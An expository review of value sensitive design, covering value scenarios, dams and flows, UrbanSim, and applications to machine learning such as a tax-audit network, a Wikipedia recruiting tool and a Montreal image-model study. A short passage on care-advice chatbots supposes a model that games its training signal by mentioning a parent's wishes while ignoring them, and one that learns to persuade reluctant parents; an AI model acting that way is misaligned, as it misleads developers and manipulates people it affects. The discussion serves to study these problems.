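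Czeskis and colleagues wrote about 20 value scenarios before they studied phones that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, a widowed father named Paul trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben, until a colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't monitor a teenager is negligent. Paul secretly installs an application that can read Ben's messages and switch on his phone's microphone. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns a good deal about Ben's best friend and begins to wonder whether he is spying on the friend too. Then Ben finds out, and their relationship never fully recovers. The story identifies the friend as a stakeholder, whom a list of users would omit, and suggests that monitoring could change what people expect of a good parent. It is not evidence that monitoring would have these effects, and a designer with different views could have written a story in which the application saves Ben's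 life.

Stakeholders can also write the scenarios. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, among others, to write about how a mobile phone could keep them safe. One young man wrote that he would use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking, even a broken one, made dangerous drivers less likely to stop. Another young man thought phones did not keep people safe, because someone who called the police might get beaten up later for "snitching". A designer who assumed that safety meant a quick way to call the police would have served him badly.

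Value sketches serve a similar purpose through drawing. In a study of web security, researchers asked people to draw a secure connection. One participant drew information protected by encryption while it travelled, and another drew a protective boundary around a place on the web. The second participant's drawing revealed a misunderstanding she might never have mentioned in an interview, and which could lead someone to send private details to a dishonest site.

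In value source analysis, designers list separately the values the project has committed to, their own personal values and the values of the stakeholders, and look for differences. The team behind UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow, found that its members leaned towards protecting the environment, although the project had promised to treat environmental and economic aims even-handedly. They scheduled regular design reviews to guard against this leaning. The method gives a team a record of whose values a decision serves and a reason to check particular decisions. It depends on the designers being aware of their values and honest about them, which may be too much to expect of people who regard their own politics as common sense.

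### Evidence that the method works

The best evidence for value sensitive design is that it has repeatedly changed what designers knew or did. The browser team discovered that too many requests undermine consent, and the "Room with a View" team studied people whom an ordinary test of an office display would have left out. These are real benefits, though nobody knows how often the method produces them.

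Friedman and colleagues do not report, in either the early account or the 2017 survey, any comparison between teams that used value sensitive design and similar teams that did not. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement in the designs comes from the method and how much from having thoughtful researchers spend years on a problem. Good user research might also have revealed the trouble with constant requests, for example. The attention to indirect stakeholders is more likely to be distinctive to the method, because user research by definition starts with users.

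Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method. Friedman was an author of the browser review, the privacy study and the office experiment. In the 2017 survey, she and her co-authors list the founding studies for each of the 14 methods, and they, their students or their close collaborators wrote nearly all of those studies. This is natural in a survey of where methods came from, and the team did publish a disappointing result about its own display. But people who invent a method are likely to use it unusually well and to choose problems that suit it. Friedman and her co-authors describe their advice on adapting the methods as "based on our experience only".

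Many other researchers have taken up the approach. A search in October 2017 found more than 3,500 works containing the phrase "value sensitive design", with over 400 new ones in each of the two previous years. Despite this academic popularity, the method could still have little effect on the products most people use.

A fairer test would give several teams the same brief, have only some of them use the method, and ask outsiders to assess the results without knowing which teams had used it. The assessors could measure how many users understood what they had agreed to and how many bystanders objected. But one team's browser might be easier to understand while another's interrupted people less, and the assessors would then have to decide how to weigh comprehension against distraction.

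## What value sensitive design does when people's values conflict

As the browser project showed, a user may want both to know what websites do with her data and to read without interruption. Value sensitive design has no fixed ranking of values to settle how much interruption is too much. It gives designers some advice and a few techniques, which work better for some conflicts than for others.

Values conflict when a design that serves one value, or one group's values, hinders another. The browser user's conflict is between two of her own values, and she bears the loss either way, so designers can reasonably give her a setting and let her choose. Conflicts can also arise within a community. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues describe Nathan's study of a new ecovillage whose members wanted everyone to have fair access to information. Email sometimes hindered this, because some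 members had little money or little skill with computers.

A setting helps less when a design benefits one group at another's expense. The office workers in "Room with a View" could have switched off their display, but the passers-by it showed could not. Conflicts between stakeholders and designers are the easiest to miss, because designers decide which conflicts to look for. The UrbanSim team noticed its own environmental leaning, but a team whose members agree on everything may not realise it has a leaning.

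### Conflicts as constraints

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most value conflicts as constraints on what they could build rather than as either-or choices. Suppose the mother in the care-home case wants to live at home unobserved, and her daughter wants to know at once if her mother falls. If the only options are cameras in every room or nothing, one of the two women must give up what she wants. An engineer who treats both wishes as requirements might build a floor sensor that reports a fall and records nothing else.

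This approach works when people object to one detail of a design and designers can find out which one. Munson and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be if others could search online public records of house sales and political donations by state, city, postcode, home address or name. If most of the discomfort starts with searches by home address, a website can offer searches by city and still serve people who want to follow local prices.

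Designers can also change the rules around a technology. In 2007, Miller, Friedman and colleagues reported on a system that staff at a large software company used to share code and knowledge. Those who asked questions and those who contributed both had reputations to protect. The software allowed anonymous posts and gave feedback on how often people used the material. Anonymity may spare people embarrassment, but it also makes it harder for them to earn credit. The company also needed a policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews, because no software feature could make managers reward the work.

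Friedman and colleagues admit that a design that supports one value sometimes directly hinders another. In such cases they recommend "a good deal of discussion among the stakeholders" to identify workable solutions. Discussion may show that the mother would accept a sensor that alerted a neighbour instead of her daughter. But if she refuses all monitoring, there may be no workable solution, and they do not say who should give way. In practice, whoever has the least power is likely to give way. The 2017 survey recognises this danger for low-level employees, such as workers on an assembly line, and asks designers to make it as safe as possible for them to contribute. Managers are then more likely to hear their objections, but can still overrule them.

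When a value conflicts with a company's revenue, Friedman and colleagues promise less. If a standards committee is considering a protocol that threatens privacy, designers can work out an alternative that protects privacy and keeps the other properties the committee needs. Opponents of the original protocol can then show that the committee has another reasonable choice, though the committee may still adopt the original.

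### UrbanSim

The designers faced the widest disagreement in UrbanSim, a software package that predicts how a city region will develop over 20 years or more. Borning, Friedman and Kahn write in *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* that its purpose is to help citizens and local governments make more informed decisions about transport and land use. Planners give it a scenario, which is a package of policies and investments such as a new railway line or a boundary beyond which the city may not grow. The software models where people would live and work, how they would travel, and what resources they would consume. By the time Friedman and colleagues described the project, it had covered the regions around Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, Honolulu, Salt Lake City and Houston.

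The browser team could concentrate on informed consent, but no single value could guide a simulation of a whole city. Some residents wanted affordable housing or open countryside, while others wanted room for businesses to expand, short commutes, easy movement of freight or minimal government intervention. A new motorway might further several of these aims but hinder the rest.

The team responded by separating the values it would build into the simulation from the values that residents and officials would bring to it. It called the first group explicitly supported values and the second stakeholder values. It committed itself to supporting three values:

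- **Fairness**, understood as freedom from bias. The simulation should not discriminate unfairly against any group of stakeholders or favour one means of transport or one policy over another.
- **Accountability.** As far as possible, stakeholders should be able to check that the simulation reflects their values, judge whether it is valid, and decide how much confidence its results deserve.
- **Democracy.** The simulation should support the democratic process of planning. The team took this to mean that it should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance.

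For everything else, the team provided indicators, which measured features of the simulated future such as the area of rural land the city takes over each year, the shares of journeys made by car and by public transport, and how segregated poor households are from others. A web page grouped the indicators under economic, environmental and social headings, and stakeholders chose the ones that mattered to them. A farmer and a haulage company could therefore compare the same two scenarios by different measures, and although they might still disagree about the motorway, they would be using the same forecast of its effects.

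### From values to software

The commitments affected technical choices that might look unrelated to ethics, such as how finely UrbanSim divided a region. A simulation of car traffic can use large zones, because it makes little difference to a driver whether a shop is 300 metres or 1.5 kilometres away. That difference may decide whether someone on foot goes at all, so UrbanSim needed a finer spatial scale to model walking. In the Eugene and Springfield study, the grid cells were 150 metres on each side, a distance most people can walk in about two minutes.

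A coarse grid would have been biased even if nobody intended it. If the software could not represent short walks, a plan with shops near homes might have looked no better than one without them, and residents who wanted walkable neighbourhoods would have had no evidence for their plan. The team regarded the finer scale as a matter of fairness, because the simulation should not favour cars, and of democracy, because many residents had questions about walking. The finer scale was also technically demanding, because the software has to keep track of 100 smaller cells in each square zone 1.5 kilometres across.

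The team also expected to have missed some values. It kept the parts of the simulation as separate as possible, so programmers could replace the model of, say, the housing market without rewriting the rest. The software stored its results in a database, and adding an indicator usually required only a new query. The team could therefore respond quickly if residents raised a concern halfway through the planning process.

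To support accountability, the team simulated recognisable actors, such as households, businesses and property developers, because people can question assumptions about these actors more easily than they can question an abstract equation. It also published the source code, bug reports and development plans. Whenever a programmer submitted a new version, the software ran through a set of tests, and a real traffic light in the laboratory turned red if one failed. The project's website displayed a copy of the light so that anyone could see the result.

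The team also tested the simulation by starting it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, running it forward to 1994, and comparing the predicted number of jobs in each area with the actual number. The correlation was 0.917 when the comparison covered a radius of one cell. This is encouraging, but most workplaces stay where they are, so a forecast of no change might also have scored well. Comparing predicted changes with actual changes would have been a harder test, and a more relevant one because planners want to know what will change.

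### What the indicators leave out

UrbanSim is the best example of how value sensitive design can handle deep disagreement, since the designers did not have to decide whether countryside matters more than jobs. But because the simulation predicts outcomes, it serves people who judge a policy by its outcomes better than people who judge it on other grounds. Property rights, for example, were on the team's list of stakeholder values. A landowner may think that a growth boundary wrongs her because the government has no right to stop her from building on her own land. An indicator could show how much the price of her land would fall, but she would have the same complaint if the price went up.

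A related problem is that residents could choose only from indicators the team had selected. The team drew these from research on how people think about the environment, communities' own indicator projects and policy literature. Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005), in *Informing public deliberation*, drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a decision is legitimate if those it affects could accept it after a free exchange of reasons. The team later designed a process that let outside organisations influence which indicators came next and argue openly for their own values. This gave more influence over the selection to groups with the staff and time to take part.

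The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design has no clear method for identifying stakeholders. UrbanSim shows how hard this can be, because many of the people who will live with a motorway in 20 years are still children or live somewhere else. The rule of thumb that designers should prioritise strongly affected people and large groups gives no way to compare 1,000 residents who would lose their homes with a million future commuters. The 2017 survey says that designers should give reasons for the groups they include, and that their reasons for leaving others out can be equally important. This partly answers Manders-Huits, because outsiders can criticise a choice of stakeholders once they know the reasons for it, but two teams could still give good reasons for different choices.

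### Lists and universal values

The menu of indicators is part of a larger dispute over whether designers should start with a list of values. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued in 2009 that a ready-made classification can keep researchers from noticing the values that people in a particular place express. They wanted researchers to begin by discovering values through fieldwork, and illustrated this approach with three case studies.

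Friedman and colleagues' table of 13 values gives some support to this objection. They explain that nine of the values, including privacy, autonomy and property, are based on two traditions in moral philosophy, one that judges acts by duties and rights and another that judges them by consequences. They chose the other four, such as courtesy and calmness, for their relevance to system design. Filial duty is missing from the table, and the closest values to it, loyalty and devotion, appear only among the many other values that the table could have included.

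Starting with fieldwork has its own weakness. Friedman and colleagues point out that people cannot directly reflect on some of their ideas about trust or privacy, so asking "What is privacy?" may produce little. They recommend first working out what the topic involves and then asking about a concrete situation. An interviewer without a list still has expectations about what matters, and they are harder to criticise because they are not written down. It seems best to use a list as a source of questions and to check whether people keep raising things it leaves out.

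Friedman and colleagues hold that all cultures share some values, though not all, and express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, for example, but they have conventions that give people some forms of privacy. On this view, researchers are more likely to find a value everywhere when they describe it more abstractly, and they will see more variation when they describe it through particular acts. Friedman and colleagues present the existence of shared values as an empirical claim supported by a large body of psychological and anthropological evidence.

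The claim can protect people. A company that sold cameras for shared bedrooms might argue that families who sleep in one room do not care about privacy, and the Inuit example shows why this would be a bad inference. But the claim is hard to test unless researchers say in advance what would count against it. If every difference between cultures can count as a different expression of the same value, no finding could show that a value was missing. Agreement at the abstract level also does little to resolve conflicts. Two families may both value privacy and believe that children should look after their parents, but still disagree about whether a daughter may read her mother's medical records.

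In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) argue that the approach overclaims in several respects and that this has discouraged other people from adopting it. They recommend giving lists of values more context and taking a more pluralistic position on universal values, which moderates the claim Alan Borning had made earlier with Friedman and Kahn. The method loses little by this change, because the UrbanSim team needed to know who in the region valued open countryside, not whether everyone on earth did.

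Borning and Muller also wanted publications to make clearer whether readers are hearing the participants' voice or the researchers'. The 2017 survey, which Borning co-wrote, adopts part of this advice by asking researchers to describe their own background and perspective. It quotes a statement from a project in Rwanda, in which Yoo and colleagues explain that the work began with researchers at American and Canadian universities, developed further with Rwandan counsellors and interpreters, and was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. The statement helps readers consider whether survivors might have spoken differently to other people, but it does not give survivors any more control over what the researchers ask or publish.

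### Value dams and flows

UrbanSim could offer many indicators because an extra one did little harm to people who ignored it. Many designs allow only one version for everyone, so designers have to remove some options. Miller and colleagues used a method for this called value dams and flows. Designers ask stakeholders about each option and drop the value dams, which are options that even a small percentage strongly oppose. Among the rest, they favour the value flows, which are options that many people find appealing.

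Suppose a company plans a chatbot for families deciding about care, and asks 80 relatives and 20 older parents about four possible features.

| Possible feature | Strongly object | Welcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists local alternatives to a care home | 2 | 72 |
| Asks what the parent wants before giving advice | 5 | 61 |
| Remembers the parent's medical details | 8 | 83 |
| Lets the parent read the conversation | 14 | 45 |

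If the company drops every feature that at least 10% strongly object to, it loses only the last one. It would favour the other three because each has the support of more than 60 people. If it sets the threshold at 7%, it would also drop the memory for medical details, the most popular feature in the table. At 5%, it would drop the question about the parent's wishes as well.

The 2017 survey reports that researchers have used a threshold of around 7–10% and calls the right figure an open research question. In this example, what happens to the most popular feature depends on which figure in that range is chosen. More research could show how many people stop using a chatbot at each level of objection, but whoever sets the threshold must still judge how many users' convenience is worth one person's strong objection to a machine that remembers her illness. Setting the threshold for a welcome feature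 requires a similar choice, since a company that required 65 supporters would no longer favour the question about the parent's wishes.

The choice of people to ask matters just as much. Suppose all eight who object to the memory for medical details are parents, so 40% of the parents object. If the company had asked 90 relatives and ten parents, the same rate of objection among parents would have produced four objectors, and the feature would have survived at a threshold of either 7% or 10%. With 50 of each and the same rate, there would have been 20 objectors, and it would have failed at both thresholds.

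The method also does not account for people's reasons, so a veto for small groups protects the weak only if they are the ones who object. Suppose the 14 who object to letting parents read the conversation are all relatives who would rather discuss the move in secret. Their objection removes the one feature that would have shown the mother the advice about her own home.

Dams and flows can also leave a designer with no options. The company has to decide whether its chatbot will write a letter to persuade a reluctant parent to move. If 12 people strongly object to its writing such letters and 15 strongly object to its refusing, the method rules out both, although the chatbot must do one or the other. It is a practical shortcut and lacks the guarantees that theorists look for in formal rules for combining judgments.

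Strong objections still deserve extra weight, because an average or a simple majority vote can hide serious harm to a few people. Denning and colleagues used the method to study the security of pacemakers and other implanted heart devices. They showed patients rough models of several solutions, including a bracelet printed with the device's password and a tattoo that encoded it as a barcode. For most patients, an extra bracelet is at worst a nuisance, but a patient who hates the idea of a tattoo would have to accept one or go without the security it provides. The researchers removed approaches that patients found objectionable. Czeskis and colleagues similarly used dams to identify when a phone application should not collect certain data about teenagers for their parents.

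In small studies, however, stating the rule as a percentage is misleading. One objector among 12 patients is more than 8%, so a threshold of 7% gives each patient a veto. If the hospital could offer bracelets to some patients and tattoos to others, it would not need the veto. The dams and flows method makes most sense when everyone must have the same design and the harm to objectors is severe, but designers have to judge whether a case meets those conditions.

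### The need for an ethical theory

Manders-Huits also warned that designers may move from what people value to what is right without an argument. Dams and flows makes this easy. A survey can establish that eight people strongly object to a feature, but concluding that the company ought to drop it requires a further premise, for instance that nobody should have to accept a serious intrusion for other people's convenience. Friedman and colleagues accept the gap between "is" and "ought", but their method helps designers much more with collecting the facts than with defending the premise.

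UrbanSim avoided the problem for its three explicitly supported values because the team committed to them rather than deriving them from a survey. Such commitments still need justification. According to the 2017 survey of value sensitive design methods, participants may negotiate a principled analysis of a project's explicit values through public processes, or the values may be tied to funding sources. A public process gives residents some reason to accept the result. A funder's requirements explain why a team supports a value but do not justify supporting it.

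In 2018, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued that designers who use value sensitive design need to add an ethical theory to it. Without one, they said, designers cannot distinguish moral values from mere preferences and may have no principled way to limit which values they consider. They favoured a mid-level theory, which is more specific than a general account of morality but covers more than a single case. A well-known example from medical ethics is the set of principles that doctors should respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly.

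UrbanSim's indicator of how far poor households live apart from others shows why value sensitive design could benefit from an ethical theory. One resident may choose the indicator because she wants rich and poor to live in the same neighbourhoods, and another because he wants to keep poor families away from his street. The software gives both the same number, and the team had promised not to rule out any stakeholder values in advance. In Friedman's descriptive sense, the second resident's wish is a value like any other. An ethical theory that included a principle of justice would let the designers say that this wish deserves no weight.

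Friedman and colleagues could answer that voters, courts and elected officials should decide such questions, and that a simulation that took sides would lose the trust of half the region. This answer is reasonable for UrbanSim, whose results go to public bodies with their own laws against discrimination. It is weaker for a product that acts directly on what a user wants, because the request may harm someone else before anyone checks it.

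Adding an ethical theory to value sensitive design would not remove the conflicts. In the care-home case, designers would still have to weigh respect for autonomy against the avoidance of harm, and stakeholders who rejected the theory could ask why it should govern a product they have to live with. Value sensitive design already draws on theories of duty, consequences and virtue, but it has no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Leading researchers in the field still regard these problems as unsolved. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list value tensions, how to frame and prioritise values, and how to account for power among eight "grand challenges" for the field.

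A mid-level theory would be most useful for ruling out some demands before designers look for a compromise. The UrbanSim team, for example, could have added opposition to segregation by wealth to its commitments to fairness, accountability and democracy, and refused to present more segregation as an improvement. It would then have had to defend this fourth commitment to residents who disagreed, as it already had to defend the other three. Even the commitment to democracy may depend on a particular account of the good.

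## Value sensitive design applied to machine learning

When the UrbanSim team wanted its simulation to treat pedestrians fairly, its programmers could make the grid cells smaller. Developers of machine learning systems often have no comparable setting to adjust, because they do not write the system's behaviour directly. They choose examples and a measure of success, and the system learns to do well on that measure. Designers can still work out whom the system affects and what those people value, but it is harder to build those values into the system and check that they remain.

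### What changes when a system learns

In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that wants software to pick out tax returns for closer inspection. The office uses a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the numerical weights of its internal connections. Its inputs include the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, and the taxpayer's age and address.

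To try to keep bias out of the network, designers can withhold the taxpayer's ethnicity and her postcode, which may act as a proxy for ethnicity. But the network may still learn a bias from an unrepresentative set of past returns, or from the inspectors' decisions it is trained to imitate. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias emergent, because it arises from the learning without anyone intending it, and opaque, because people may not be able to find it by examining the network.

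They suggest training the network to select returns fairly as well as to find fraud. This requires a measure of fairness that a computer can calculate, and different measures can require different selections. Suppose two districts each file 100 returns, of which 20 are fraudulent in the first district and five in the second, and the network can identify every fraudulent return. If the office inspects 20 returns from each district, including all the fraudulent ones, it inspects 15 honest taxpayers in the second district and none in the first. If it inspects only the fraudulent returns, it inspects no honest taxpayers, but the first district gets four times as many inspections. The designers therefore need a much more exact definition of fairness than UrbanSim's commitment to freedom from bias.

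The network could also become unfair after release if it keeps learning from each year's inspections. A chatbot's developer faces a similar problem at every update, because test results for the old model may not hold for the new one.

### A design process that continues after release

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three modifications to value sensitive design. One is to add seven principles written for AI, taken from work on "AI for social good". These include testing a system in small steps before releasing it widely, protecting privacy, and removing irrelevant variables that could make its results unfair. The principles connect abstract values such as fairness to technical requirements that a programmer can act on.

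Another modification distinguishes the values a system promotes from the values it respects. Umbrello and van de Poel take promoted values, such as good health, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and respected values from a European Union expert group: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Designers should advance a promoted value as far as they can, while a respected value sets a limit that the design may not cross. A chatbot for families might relieve carers as much as possible but never help them deceive a parent. The distinction is useful because it keeps designers from trading respected values off against other goals. However, it does not settle which values should be limits. In the care-home case, the daughter might choose her mother's safety, and the mother her own autonomy.

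The last modification extends the process over the system's whole life. Designers analyse the context, identify values, turn them into requirements, and build and test prototypes. They monitor the system after its release and start again if it has unexpected effects.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende ("Corona Data Donation"), an app that Germany's public health institute introduced in April 2020. Users volunteered their postcode and data from their smartwatches and phones, such as resting heart rate, sleep and activity, so that the institute could map possible infections. The app promoted health but also had to avoid harm. One principle for avoiding harm is privacy protection, which designers can implement through technical choices such as replacing names with pseudonyms or deleting data after a fixed period. The institute used pseudonyms, but someone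 might still identify a user from the data, and a map of infections could lead to discrimination against a whole neighbourhood.

Other risks depended on how people would behave. Employers might make such an app compulsory, or users might feel so safe that they stopped keeping their distance. Nobody can discover these effects by reading the code, so Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials of increasing size, as with new medicines. The institute had released the app without such trials because of the emergency, a decision Umbrello and van de Poel think may have been unwise.

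The example is weak evidence for the process because Umbrello and van de Poel applied the process after the app was built and report no interviews with its users. They also call it a contact tracing app, although the app they describe collects health data and keeps no record of whom people meet. Some of the risks they discuss, such as users switching off their phones to hide a contact, apply to tracing apps rather than to this one. A closer analysis of the context, the first phase of their own process, should have revealed the difference.

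### Keeping a system correctable

Designing for values from the start reduces careless mistakes, but van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that it cannot prevent effects that nobody could have foreseen, or that depend on what a system learns and how people later use it. He rejects the proposal to give AI systems moral reasoning so that they can regulate themselves, because researchers were far from building that capacity and because adding complicated machinery to control a system often produces more surprises. Chatbots can now discuss moral cases at length, which somewhat weakens the first reason but not the second.

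Van de Poel's alternative is to design for meta-values, which govern how a system may change but not what it should do. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. A system is reversible if people can return it to an earlier version, for instance because it regularly stores copies of itself. It is adaptable if people can alter it, and transparent, in this sense, if they can find out how and why it changed. He wants designers to build in these meta-values as hard constraints that learning cannot remove.

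He leaves fairness and avoiding harm off the list, even though nobody is likely to want unfair or harmful systems in future. What counts as fairness or harm depends on context and may change, so he thinks designers should deal with those values in each system, where they can revise their decisions. For example, people might come to see constant monitoring of frail parents as a serious harm, and developers could act on that if the system were correctable.

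This makes meta-values attractive where people disagree. Developers who put safety first and those who put autonomy first both have a reason to want a system they can correct, since either group might be wrong. But van de Poel asks only that changes to the system be reversible, not all of its consequences, and restoring an earlier version of a chatbot does not bring the mother home. Some meta-values are also much harder to guarantee than others. Developers can easily save a copy of a network, but no rule in the code can ensure that people will understand why millions of its weights changed. To investigate why a chatbot had begun to side with families, its developers might have to keep the private conversations it learned from. A company that has published its model's weights also cannot recall other people's copies.

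Van de Poel also wants designers to leave room for people to intervene and to use a system in their own way, partly because later users may have different priorities from its designers. He accepts that this can increase misuse, and that safety sometimes matters more. For example, he thinks the safety of a chain saw that runs only when both hands are on it is worth the user's loss of freedom. The value of correctability also depends on who exercises it, because a developer could use the same controls to correct a chatbot's mistakes or to remove a protection that users rely on.

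### Recruiting editors for Wikipedia

An early project on Wikipedia shows how designers can correct an algorithm while people are using it. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) set out to build a tool that would recommend new members to WikiProjects, volunteer groups that improve articles on a topic such as military history or medicine. The number of active WikiProjects had fallen from a peak of about 2,157 to 506 by July 2017. The researchers followed five steps: understand the stakeholders, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to work with it, deploy and refine the algorithms, and evaluate them.

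They posted questions to 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects joined the discussion. Many organisers wanted recruits but preferred people with some editing experience, while Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep beginners, who were leaving in large numbers. The organisers also objected to automatic invitations, and one wrote that the point was to help editors, "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

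Zhu and colleagues responded much as designers do when they use value dams and flows. They dropped automatic invitations, so the tool only recommended people and an organiser decided whom to invite. They ranked beginners and more experienced newcomers separately, because the experienced editors might have crowded out the beginners in a single ranking. They also ran four algorithms side by side instead of choosing one theory of who fits a project. Two matched people by the topics they edited and two by their links to existing members.

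After the first batch of recommendations, organisers complained that some candidates had histories of vandalism, and the researchers added filters to exclude editors who had been banned or warned. They also rewrote the explanations, which had summarised research findings, to state why a candidate might be useful to the project.

Over six months, 16 organisers representing 18 projects used the tool. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations, inviting 34% of the experienced newcomers and 32% of the beginners. The simplest algorithm counted a person's recent edits to the project's articles. Organisers invited 47% of its candidates, compared with 16% to 28% for the other three algorithms. However, this comparison favours the organisers' own view, because some had said beforehand that shared interests mattered more than personal links. Earlier research had found that newcomers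 with strong links to members also thrive.

Organisers and invited editors responded well, and experienced newcomers who received an organiser's invitation became significantly more active in the project than a baseline group. This result is better than most in value sensitive design because it concerns what people did afterwards. However, Zhu and colleagues report the main gain among experienced newcomers, and Wikipedia had at least as great a need to keep beginners. Their initial survey also went only to the organisers who would use the tool, and they relied on earlier studies for information about the newcomers it ranked.

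The project was easier to correct than the tax office's neural network would be. Its algorithms counted edits or calculated how similar two people's editing histories were, so programmers could respond to a complaint about vandals by adding a filter. A later study, *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), applied the method to Wikipedia's machine learning systems. According to *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), that work stressed that values must also shape the interface and working practices around an algorithm. Letting organisers handle the invitations on Wikipedia was such a choice, and any algorithm would have allowed it.

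### The three investigations and a language model

Building a chatbot has rough counterparts to the three investigations. Developers do conceptual work when they write criteria for good answers, empirical work when they collect human judgments of sample answers, and technical work when they train and test the model. But they often don't move back and forth among the three, which is what led the browser team to revise its idea of consent.

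Suppose raters for a care-advice chatbot must prefer answers that respect everyone's autonomy, but have no guidance for cases where a mother's autonomy conflicts with her daughter's. Each rater then has to decide how to handle the conflict, and the reward model learns whichever interpretation is most common among them. A thorough conceptual investigation would have settled the question before the rating began.

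In the empirical stage, a rater may dislike both answers because neither asks what the mother wants. If the form requires a choice, the rater still has to reward one of them. An interviewer who asked the rater to explain the choice would learn that both answers were poor, and the developers could then revise the criteria and write new answers. Simple comparisons also don't record how strongly people object, so a small group with a serious complaint cannot veto an answer as it could under value dams and flows.

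The technical investigation should continue after training, because a model can score better without doing what the developers hoped. It might learn to mention the mother's wishes and then recommend the care home regardless of what they are. Testers would need to change only the mother's wishes in the request and see whether the advice changed.

Feedback is most likely to leave out indirect stakeholders, because it comes from raters and users. If the chatbot writes a letter that persuades the mother to move, the daughter can give it a good rating, but the mother can't rate it. Retraining the model on such ratings would make it better at persuading reluctant parents. Paid raters might try to imagine the mother's view, but they could underestimate her objections, as the men who watched the screen in "Room with a View" underestimated the objections of men in the plaza.

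A developer could recruit older people who have faced such a move and ask them to read the letters as recipients. This is practical for a chatbot that only gives advice about care, but harder for a general chatbot, which can affect almost anyone. Friedman's rule of thumb about strongly affected people would still help narrow the task. Developers could begin with requests where a user wants to influence or judge someone else, such as a persuasive letter, a job reference or a complaint about a neighbour, and ask people in that other person's position to rate the answers.

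### Public spaces in Montreal

Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, came closer to asking the people a design would affect. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal, including groups for disabled people, migrants and older people. They wanted to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text, so that its pictures of parks, streets and squares would reflect local people's ideas of a good public space.

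In six workshops, 28 participants compared photographs of existing places and described their reactions, which gave the researchers 634 concepts. The researchers merged these into 35 criteria, which participants ranked and refined into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The short list made rating possible but grouped quite different needs under one heading. Accessibility, for example, includes both ramps for wheelchair users and tactile indicators for blind people, and a square can have one without the other.

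Residents then worked with architects and computer scientists to write 440 descriptions of public spaces, and a language model produced about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 images for each description, and the researchers kept the four that differed most. The dataset has 37,710 comparisons over 13,462 images. Eighteen people made the 35,510 comparisons used for training. Each annotator saw two images at a time, with three of the six criteria chosen at random. For each criterion she rated, she moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle if she had no preference.

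The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which requires one winner and one loser in each pair. They therefore ignored how far an annotator had moved the slider and took a majority vote across her criteria. Suppose she judged the left image slightly safer and slightly more comfortable, but far less accessible because it showed steps at the entrance. The left image would win by two votes to one, and training would push the model towards it. The vote could therefore override some of an annotator's own values before anyone compared her preferences with her neighbours'.

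Participants favoured the trained model's images over the original's in 700 comparisons, favoured the original's in 300, and were neutral in about 1,100. (Mushkani and colleagues give a total of 2,200 comparisons, but these counts add up to 2,100, the figure in the later *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026).) Participants therefore favoured the trained model in 70% of the comparisons where they expressed a preference, but in a third of all comparisons.

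The improvement was greatest for criteria with more training data, such as comfort and invitingness. The new images tended to have clearer walkways and better seating, but ramps, tactile paving and signs in several languages appeared inconsistently. In one test, the researchers asked for a shopping mall with ramps, and a version trained only on accessibility added more stairs. This image shows that a model can learn from ratings labelled "accessibility" without learning what a wheelchair user needs, although one image does not show that the training generally made accessibility worse. Comparisons between a model's own images may be particularly poor at teaching this, because raters cannot choose a usable ramp when neither image has one.

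The researchers also left neutral answers out of the training, and these were especially common for inclusivity and diversity. A neutral answer could mean that two images were equally good, that both were bad, or that the annotator could not judge inclusivity from a picture. Developers would have no reason to change anything in the first case, but they would need better images in the second and a different way of consulting people in the third. By discarding these answers, the researchers lost information about the values that were hardest to depict, which included some of the main reasons for consulting residents.

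Mushkani and colleagues interpret the many neutral answers partly as a sign of conflicting values. That may be right, but descriptions written by people led to fewer neutral answers than descriptions written by a language model, which suggests that some pairs of images looked too similar. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* proposes that a high rate of neutral answers should trigger a review, a narrower use of the system or another method of consultation. This is sensible, because a planner who knew only the 70% figure might believe that residents endorsed the new images.

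The result also depends on who made the comparison. Most participants favoured the trained model at least slightly, but two who had joined after the workshops showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the model may have mainly pleased those who had helped to define the criteria. The consultation recorded accessibility and comfort separately, and this difference was lost in training. Mushkani and colleagues published the ratings by criterion, so other developers could train a model that preserves the distinction.

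### What reviews can show

Mushkani and colleagues describe their work as participatory action research, although it included conceptual, empirical and technical work. Conversely, Umbrello and van de Poel discuss value sensitive design at length, but their worked example contains no empirical investigation of their own. Counting the AI papers that mention the method would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many researchers use it.

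*Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) assessed health studies from 2022 and 2023 for elements of the method, whether or not the researchers had named it. *Designing Value Sensitive AI*, a summary from the German research institute CAIS, reports on a systematic review by Cociancig and Heuer of how AI researchers describe and carry out the three investigations. Such reviews need a strict standard because a project can do all three investigations without connecting them. If developers interview patients only after training a model, for example, the interviews can't influence the training.

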